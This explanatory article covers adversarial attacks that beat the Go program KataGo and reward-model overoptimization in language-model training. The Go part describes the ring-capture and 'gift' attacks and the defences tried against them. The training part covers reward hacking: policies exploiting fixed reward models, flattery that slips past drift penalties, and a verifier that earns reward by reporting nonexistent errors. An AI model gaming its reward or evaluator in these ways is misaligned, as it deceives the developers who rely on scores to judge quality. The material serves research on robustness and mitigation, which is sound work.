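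Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. Their "gift" adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays better than the best humans. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's groups that had seemed dead survives. The mistake is especially odd because KataGo trained under this rule and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves.

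The gift attack depends more on a shallow search than the cyclic attack does. It works only if KataGo searches the gift enough to choose it, but not enough to reach what happens a few moves later. The attack becomes much less effective above 1,024 visits, and Pelrine could make it work only against KataGo without search. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so an attacker can put the capture further out of the search's reach.

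In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary's win rate fell to 0% in 200 games and the cyclic adversary's fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. KataGo evidently learns to handle the attacks it trains on, but it still loses to the larger rings.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues next ran repeated rounds of training in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general strength.

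After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against when it used at least 16 visits. The team then trained another adversary against this final version of KataGo, using 26% as much compute as KataGo's own training. The new adversary won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. It also won 36% of games against KataGo's own December 2023 network, which it had never played, when that network used 4,096 visits.

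Every adversary in the series captured rings, but the rings and the groups inside them varied in size and position. These differences hardly matter to a human player, because the defense is always to capture the inside group before losing the ring. KataGo apparently had to learn each variation separately.

A defense also has to work against attackers that weren't used in its training. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new adversary, starting from an early version of the original that had not yet learned to make rings. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. The new adversary also makes a ring, and it leaves many of its own stones open to capture. It then threatens to cut the ring, and KataGo responds by filling the ring's last liberty, even though capturing almost any of the loose stones would have saved the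 ring.

The fresh adversary searched slightly more than KataGo did, with 600 visits to 512, but this doesn't explain its success, because it still won 13% of the games when it didn't search at all. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 4%. Another new adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

The defense also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final version was about 107 Elo below the KataGo it started from, though still clearly superhuman. The attacks mainly limited the number of rounds, because they used 18 times as much computation as the defensive training. Nine rounds may have been too few, and a way of finding attacks with less computation would allow many more.

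### Replacing the convolutions

If Wu's explanation is right, a network that doesn't pass information from neighbor to neighbor might avoid the problem. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other in each layer. With 65,536 visits, theirs won two of three games against professionals.

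The transformer was vulnerable to the same attack. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The further training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat.

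The transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11 × 11 board, where Tseng and colleagues set up a position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, it gave White 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly too. Because the board is small, the error is less likely to have come from the network having too few layers to connect distant points, although a much deeper transformer might still do better.

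In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post that summarizes the study, a reader who had earlier suspected convolutions conceded the point. The reader also suggested that the newer attacks may work by delaying the collapse for so many moves that the network doesn't detect it. This fits the gift attack and the fresh ring attack, which lose most of their effectiveness against deeper searches. It fits the attack with the largest rings less well, since that attack still won 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

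### Why suspicion falls on self-play

KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and SAI come from different teams, but all learned by AlphaZero-style self-play. *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, also lists the closed programs FineArt and Golaxy as vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, now that convolutions have been largely ruled out. A program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings.

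Some evidence suggests that the weakness grows with skill. The transformer became more vulnerable to the ring attacks as training made it stronger, and so did a convolutional network trained for comparison. Wang and colleagues had noticed that one of KataGo's early networks resisted some attacks because it played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do. Self-play teaches a program to stop playing such moves, even where one would save a ring.

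This is still an argument by elimination, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the cause might be deep learning more generally. Self-play explains why ordinary training never corrected the error, but not why KataGo still couldn't handle slightly different rings after nine rounds of training against ring attacks. That looks more like a failure to learn the general idea of a ring, which could happen with other training methods too.

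A better test would be to train a strong Go program against a varied population of opponents, or with a method designed to approach unexploitable play, and then attack it in the same way. Both teams recommend this kind of work, but neither study includes such a program. DeepMind used a method of the second kind to train DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego.

### How serious the weakness is

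People had used KataGo for years as a sparring partner and to analyze games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Ratings from normal games are therefore still a good guide to how KataGo will do against normal opponents, but not to how it will do against an attacker with a large computing budget or a player who has studied the attacker's games.

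The defenses made attacks harder. Wang and colleagues' first attempt to beat the defended KataGo gained wins much more slowly than the original attack, and they roughly estimated that reaching a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits would take 10,000 GPU-days. They thought that far more defensive training might make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical. But Tseng and colleagues reached a 75% win rate against a later network with far fewer than 10,000 GPU-days. The compute used to train the adversary, as a share of KataGo's, was also about the same in 2024 as in 2022, although the adversary won fewer games.

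Whether KataGo counts as robust depends partly on the standard. Tseng and colleagues propose three:

- **Human robustness:** there should be no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. KataGo fails this badly, since amateurs can defend against all of these attacks.
- **Training cost:** an adversary that wins reliably should be expensive to train. By this standard the defenses helped somewhat.
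- **Search:** a program should correct its mistakes when it has more time. KataGo does improve, but it needs more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a fixed copy of itself.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because a robust program should be easy to build for it. There are few legal moves, the programs are far better than people, and the whole task is playing against an opponent. They infer that robustness will be harder to achieve in more open-ended settings. This is a reasonable warning, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. An adversary also has a large advantage when it can play a million games against an opponent that never changes. A program that kept learning during the attack would be a harder target, but neither team tested one.

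The newest network in these studies dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack them because their modified software couldn't run them. There seems to be no published attack on those larger networks, and no new defense from 2025 or 2026, so the win rates above describe KataGo as it was in mid-2024.

Shin Jin-seo seems to have beaten KataGo by ordinary means in July 2026, so his victory doesn't fill the gap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he opened the second game with a long, complicated sequence that used up space on the board and left KataGo less room to overcome its handicap. He won that game by 4.5 points. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that he won the deciding game by 11.5.

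A month later Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. He described confusing moves that gradually wear the program down, which resembles the cyclic attack, and Pelrine had already won a nine-stone game with that attack. But *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (三言财经, 2026), which reports the remarks, gives no game records and doesn't identify the program. Ke also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known about the flaw, but nobody outside DeepMind can test that claim.

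## Reward models with no final score behind them

KataGo's forecast can be badly wrong until the move before it loses a ring of stones, but the final score under the rules still settles who won. A summary of an article or an answer to a medical question never gets such a score. Gehrmann notes that no single objective number captures the value of a generated text. Early attempts to train text generators by reinforcement learning rewarded them for using the same words as a reference text, and some learned to produce garbled language that scored well.

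Without a final score, no later result shows that an evaluation was wrong. People can judge the outputs, but not millions of them, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use the model to score everything else. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this method, known as RLHF, in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to people's preferences, and train the language model to score well on it. Developers now also use verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs some code, for tasks that are closer to Go.

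### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

People usually compare two outputs instead of grading each one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The reward model gives each output a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a prediction:

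P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula predicts that people prefer A 69% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the person's actual choice, which is 0.37 if she picks A and 1.17 if she picks B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all comparisons. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a difference of 0.8 is about 139 points.

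Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 69% to 67%. The predicted probability of any choice therefore never falls below 5%, which keeps a careless answer about an obvious pair from having a huge effect.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding 100 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. By contrast, a value network's output of 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, means a 70% chance of winning, and anyone can test that estimate by playing out games from the position.

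### Training a policy against the model

The policy then learns to produce outputs that score well, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Training maximizes

average r(x, y) − λ × KL

where x is the prompt, y is the policy's answer and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average of ln(p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, where p is the current policy and p₀ the starting one. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

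p(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with an example of three possible answers, whose numbers are adapted here. Answers A, B and C have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 for a misleading feature that only C has. The scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

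| Penalty λ | A | B | C | KL | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 3.05 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With a strong penalty, training mostly replaces B with A, and quality improves. As the penalty weakens, C comes to make up most of the answers. This reward model would score well in a test on the starting policy's answers, because it ranks A and B correctly and they make up 98% of those answers.

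A value network predicts the result of a game, so losses in self-play would eventually lower an inflated score like C's. A reward model is used where there is no final result to check its scores against. If developers hold the model fixed, C's score stays at 0.64 however often the policy produces C.

### Pong

Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in a video game. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games from comparisons of one- to two-second clips. The reward model normally kept learning from new clips as the agent improved. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the tasks' real rewards.

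The team then tried using only comparisons collected at the beginning of training. In Pong, where each side tries to hit a ball past the other, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them. This produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The game's real score supplied the comparisons in these tests, so human error didn't cause the failure. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the change in the agent's behavior, which meant that the reward model captured only part of the real reward. A beginner at Pong rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably showed the agent scoring very little. An outdated value network would also have misjudged the later rallies, but the agent's reward would still have been real points.

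### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same problem in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized a policy against each one, and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

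They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score over the starting policy closely followed

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. In both formulas, α describes the early gains and β how quickly they wear off.

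For best-of-n with invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The gain peaks there at 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25, with a KL of 2.5² = 6.25. It falls back to zero at d = 5.

For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this policy peaks at about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, KL is 10 and the gain is still 1.16. The gain would fall to zero at about 200 billion samples, but best-of-n would run out of computing power long before then. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

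The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is good evidence for it. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller one, although only two sizes were tested.

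If the reward model's errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, as in the simplest case of the optimizer's curse, a higher score would still mean higher true quality on average, though quality would increase less than the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality.

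The gold model is a reward model from the same GPT-3 family as the ones it evaluates. If these models share errors, human ratings could start to fall before the gold score does. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the answers people choose and what they want.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train the policy directly on comparisons and finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

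### Measurements from 2026

The same rise and fall appears with newer models and other kinds of fixed evaluator. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions. Its reward came from a cheap language model, GPT-4o mini, which checked each answer against a list of criteria called a rubric. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen's answers to a separate set of medical questions.

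Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400–600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. A constant bias in the stronger judge would shift its whole curve up or down without changing the curve's shape. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might still change as the policy changes.

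*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward appears to have been a handmade formula rather than a learned model, so this kind of failure can happen without learning from human comparisons.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In a simplified model where true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they proved that the gain is at most about

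σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

where K is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ ln(pM), extra drift can't raise this limit and risks over-optimization. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results about equally well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments selected among existing answers or reweighted them, and did not train a policy.

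### Compression, amplification and co-adaptation

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April by a different group from the one that attacked KataGo, explain these failures through three processes:

- **Compression:** the evaluator reduces many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to a simple score. A valid proof and a convincing fake can then get the same reward.
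- **Amplification:** training pushes the policy toward whatever earns that reward most cheaply, so a small flaw in the score becomes a common feature of the answers.
- **Co-adaptation:** when developers update the evaluator, the policy adapts to the new version, and the two can settle on shared blind spots.

A reward model held fixed involves only compression and amplification. Compression isn't harmful in itself. Go's outcome reduces an entire game to +1 or −1 and still works as an anchor, because winning is the program's whole task and so nothing that matters is lost. A single score for a medical answer, however, might leave out whether the answer is true.

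The survey goes too far in calling the eventual decline "a structural guarantee" when training optimizes a compressed objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount is inaccurate but ranks every answer correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Errors do harm when they favor answers that training can find.

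Results with a real reward model are mixed too. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3 to write short biographies, using a fixed reward model called ArmoRM, and checked the facts against Wikipedia. For the larger model, the share of correct facts fell from 69.6% to 65.4% in four-sentence biographies but rose from 65.3% to 72.3% in eight-sentence ones. The smaller model improved at both lengths. These results are only from the end of training, so they can't show whether any of the models had passed a peak.

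### Drift penalties

A drift penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues tried penalties of several strengths and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping the training early, and didn't raise the peak gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

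The trouble is partly that KL measures how unusual an answer is, regardless of how good or bad it is. Suppose the starting policy opens half of its answers with a compliment, and the trained policy always does so but is otherwise unchanged. The KL is ln 2, or about 0.7, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty for flattering everyone is only 0.07. Wang and colleagues make the same objection in their survey, noting that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with little effect on the total KL. The penalty can also block improvements, because it is as large for an excellent answer that the starting policy almost never gave as for a bad one that was equally rare.

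*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a failure at low drift in a legal-reasoning model. Between training steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%, and the logged KL stayed below 0.01. Training logs often give KL per token (a word or part of a word). If these do, a 300-token answer had a KL of about 2 by step 45, and the logged figure can't be compared directly with Gao and colleagues'. Even so, a low logged KL doesn't guarantee safety.

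### Early stopping

Stopping training at the peak would have saved Yang and colleagues' medical model from its decline, but developers have to know when quality has peaked. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that reward and KL, the two curves developers normally watch, don't show when quality starts to fall. Finding the peak takes a separate measure that training doesn't optimize. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge, so it is affordable every 20 steps but not for every answer.

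The separate measure also must not share the reward's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges reduced exploitation when they checked answers against the rubric, but they still preferred the trained model to the original, while judges without the rubric preferred the original. The rubric left out important flaws an answer could have, so a developer who relied on a better judge with the same rubric would have kept training.

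### Ensembles

An ensemble uses several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Christiano and colleagues averaged three, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. A more cautious method takes the lowest score:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.97 | 1.8 |
| Exploits model 1 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.93 | 0.3 |
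| Exploits all three | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.97 | 2.8 |

In these invented scores, averaging narrowly rejects the answer that one model overrates, while taking the lowest score rejects it by a wide margin. Neither method helps against the answer that all three models overrate. Models fitted to similar comparisons are likely to share some errors, just as separately trained Go programs shared a weakness to rings of stones.

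The experimental results are consistent with this. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Thomas Coste and colleagues found that ensembles substantially reduced over-optimization in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

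Yang and colleagues get a similar effect without training or running extra models. Their method, rubric dropout, ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so the same shortcut isn't rewarded every time. On the science questions, scores fell 21.5 points from their peak without dropout, 18.0 with the lower dropout rate and 16.4 with the higher one. Both dropout versions ended near 53%, compared with 46% without dropout, but still well below their own peaks of about 70%.

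## Training the reward model alongside the policy

An ensemble or a drift penalty makes a fixed evaluator harder to exploit, but the evaluator never learns from the answers that exploit it. AlphaGo Zero's value network did learn from the program's latest games. Developers of language models can do something similar by retraining the reward model as the policy changes.

### The argument and its premises

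The case for retraining has three premises:

1. A fixed evaluator becomes unreliable once the policy produces outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from.
2. New data from the current policy covers those outputs.
3. Training the evaluator on the new data corrects its scores, so updating both models keeps the score honest.

The over-optimization of fixed reward models supports the first premise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Thomas Coste and colleagues, 2023) describes the same rise and fall. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. A weak system fails in obvious ways, while a stronger one makes plausible mistakes that take closer inspection to find, so the best grader depends on the system being graded.

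A fixed evaluator can also stop being useful even when the policy isn't exploiting it. Many training methods reward an answer for scoring above the average of other answers to the same prompt. If an evaluator gives an early policy's four answers 3, 5, 6 and 8, the policy can learn from the differences. If it later gives all four answers a 9, none scores above the average, so the policy can't learn from them. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed evaluators saturated in this way, giving later answers a narrower range of scores. The University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) concludes that the evaluation of any self-improving system should itself improve automatically.

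The second premise is only partly true. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the reward model overrated answer C, which made up 2% of the starting policy's answers. Among 1,000 random pairs of those answers, only about 39 compare C with a different answer. Once training has raised C's share to 23%, about 354 do, so the new data provides far more evidence of the mistake. But at 86% the number falls to about 241, and it keeps falling as C's share rises further. New data also provides little evidence about underrated answers, just as self-play rarely tests underrated moves.

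The third premise depends on who labels the new pairs. People comparing A with C would mostly prefer A, and the reward model would learn to lower C's score. If the old reward model supplies the labels, it labels C as better, and the new model learns the same mistake from nine times as many examples. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that the labels come from a source that doesn't share the evaluator's error.

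### AlphaGo Zero as a model for alignment

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, drew a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, an October 2017 post, he argued that the system's training loop could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and it isn't clear where to get one that tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's policy instead learned to imitate its own search. If developers had another way to make a policy more capable without changing what it was trying to do, they could use that method in place of the search and run the same loop.

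Christiano didn't think tree search would be safe for pursuing a simple goal in the real world. He suggested letting the policy "think longer", for example by splitting a question into parts, answering each part and combining the answers. The policy would then learn to give the combined answer directly. This assumes the starting policy is already close to aligned.

A commenter objected that in Go "eventually someone actually wins the game", which keeps the policy tied to real outcomes. Another reader suggested that splitting questions also ends, at questions the system can answer without help. The reply was that a simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, while a question-answering system has no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than his proposal in general, and more likely to be stable.

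*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the later version of the proposal, iterated amplification, as building a training signal for hard problems out of solutions to easier ones. People split a slightly harder task into pieces that the system has already learned to do, the system trains on the combined solution, and the process repeats with harder tasks. OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero's method, which reinforces a training signal that already exists.

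A signal built this way can lose accuracy at each level. Suppose every task splits into five parts, one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong, and errors are independent. If the system gets 99% of the simplest tasks right, it gets 95% right at the next level, 78% at the one after that and 28% at the next. People who check the combined answers could catch some of these errors, but they are least able to check the hardest tasks.

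AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, points out that AlphaGo Zero's loop also introduces errors. The search favors positions that the value network overrates, and the policy only approximates the search's results. The loop still works because the search also examines what follows an overrated position and corrects the position's value. On this view, iterated amplification can tolerate errors in the imitation step as long as the next round corrects them. This is a reasonable standard, but the corrections in Go ultimately come from finished games, while iterated amplification has to get them from human judgment.

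### Repeated rounds of human feedback

The most direct way to get new labels is to ask people again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated this with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. In each round, the current policy, a 410-million-parameter language model, generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. Wolf and colleagues then fitted a new 70-million-parameter reward model and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every experiment eight times.

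In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL when each round's policy restarted from the original policy. The reward model's scores moved closer to the gold scores with each round. Improvement slowed after the third round, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth in every setting the team used.

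| Choice in each round | Most reliable option | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used for the reward model | All rounds so far | The latest 1,000, or 1,000 sampled from all rounds |
| Reward model used for training | Little difference at this size | The latest, several combined, or one with averaged weights |
| Starting point for the policy | The original policy | The last round's policy, or a blend |

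By the fourth round, pooling the data means the reward model trains on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and a larger dataset reduces over-optimization by itself. But training on only the latest 1,000 also improved greatly on the first round, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. This is good evidence for the second premise, although the first round may be a weak baseline, since Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

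Continuing from the last round's policy is the approach most like AlphaGo Zero's, and it worked worst. After the policy over-optimized again in the second round, its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had become less varied, so the better reward model had fewer distinct answers to rank. Blending the policy with its earlier starting point gave steady gains on average but didn't fix the worst runs. Evidently, a better evaluator can't always repair a policy trained by a worse evaluator. Starting again from the original policy avoids the problem but discards whatever the policy has learned.

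The same gold model labels the answers and measures success, so the test can't reveal flaws in the labels. Wolf and colleagues therefore show what repeated feedback can do when the labels are correct by definition, which isn't true of human labels.

### A proof writer and its verifier

Mathematical proofs are easier to label reliably than most writing, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used such labels to train a proof writer and a verifier together. They collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs and had experts score a sample: 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier earned a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its predicted score and s was the experts' score.

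The verifier could exploit this reward. If the experts gave a proof 0, it could earn the full reward by also scoring the proof 0, even if the error it reported did not exist. So experts also graded the verifier's written criticisms, and the team trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported errors were real. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the proof scores less accurate. Because the same meta-verifier was used for both the reward and the measurement, the gain could partly reflect its own errors.

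The verifier then served as the reward model for the proof writer, which had to assess its own proof as well. For a correctly formatted answer, the reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × (quality of the self-assessment)

where s′ is now the writer's score for its own proof and s is the verifier's. A writer that produces a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it explains accurately why the proof fails, it earns 0.24, and only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

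As the writer improved, its errors became harder for people to label. The team therefore had the verifier analyze each new proof several times and the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported an error. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine error, the proof received a score of 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human labeling.

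Repeated analysis helps with errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a flaw 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, 64 attempts have a 99.9% chance of detecting it at least once. If the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, 64 attempts are no better than one, and the proof enters the training data labeled as correct.

The final results suggest that such blind spots were not serious on contest problems. Experts graded the proofs that the verifier had rated highest, where any exploitation should be easiest to see. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human scored 90. We can't tell how much of this came from retraining the verifier, because Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a fixed one.

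### One model as player and referee

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) merges the policy and the reward model into one language model, much as AlphaGo Zero merged the policy and value networks. The model trains on three kinds of data: math and programming problems whose answers a program can check, responses that people or other models have already ranked, and open-ended instructions. For each open-ended instruction, the model writes eight responses and scores them itself, and those scores become the reward.

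On preference data, the model learns to judge by ranking the responses and earning

(pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

Three responses make three pairs, so getting two pairs right earns 1/3. The first 100 training steps leave out the open-ended instructions, so the model gets some practice at judging before its judgments count.

With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, this approach scored 44.84 on the instruction-following test AlpacaEval, compared with 42.24 when a separate reward model supplied the rewards. On problems from AIME, a difficult math contest, it scored 16.46, compared with 12.08. The advantage was less consistent elsewhere. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the approach did better than the separate reward model on instruction following, but the two versions had almost equal average math scores.

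RewardBench, which tests how well a model recognizes the better response, shows where the judging ability came from:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 57.22 |
| Checkable problems and self-scored instructions | 62.39 |
| Preferences only (the separate reward model) | 83.55 |
| Preferences and self-scored instructions | 84.70 |
| Preferences and checkable problems | 85.15 |

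Without preference data, the model remained a poor judge even though it kept judging its own answers. Lu and colleagues present a score of 85.15 as evidence that the evaluator improves along with the policy, but the model that achieved it never scored its own responses in training. With self-scored instructions added to the preference data, the model scored about one point higher than the separate reward model. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from the external labels.

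### Revising the criteria from the policy's own outputs

A story or a role-played conversation has no correct answer, so the evaluator's criteria matter even more. In EvoRS (Li and colleagues, September 2026), the reward is a small program that checks several criteria and combines the results. Every five training steps, a language model called the designer reviews the policy's recent outputs and their scores, identifies a weakness in the reward program and proposes several limited changes. The current and proposed versions then score the same stored outputs. A proposed version replaces the current one only if it fixes the weakness without making sound scores worse.

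The designer can change both the criteria and how the program combines their scores. Suppose a response contains invented statistics but scores 0.9 on each of four criteria. Adding a fifth criterion for accuracy, on which it scores 0, lowers the average only to 0.72. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5 instead would lower the score to 0.4 and train the policy much more strongly against inventing statistics.

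EvoRS improved the policy by 2.107 points on a writing benchmark and 4.767 on a role-play benchmark. Three language models acting as judges each rated its results above those of two methods with fixed criteria and two that revise only the criteria. Because the judges agreed, a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the result. But a language model also determines what counts as a weakness during training, so a flaw that all these models tend to rate highly could survive every revision.

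DUET revises an agent's written instructions without changing the network weights. It updates the grader in one round and the solver in the next, which makes it easier to see what each change did. Training uses no correct answers. DUET does use a labeled validation set to pick the best versions at the end, but a variant without that set did about as well. On four benchmarks, its solver did better than those produced by two methods with fixed evaluators, even when those methods used the benchmark's own reference evaluator. However, the model that rewrites the instructions also searches the web for good practice, which may account for part of the advantage.

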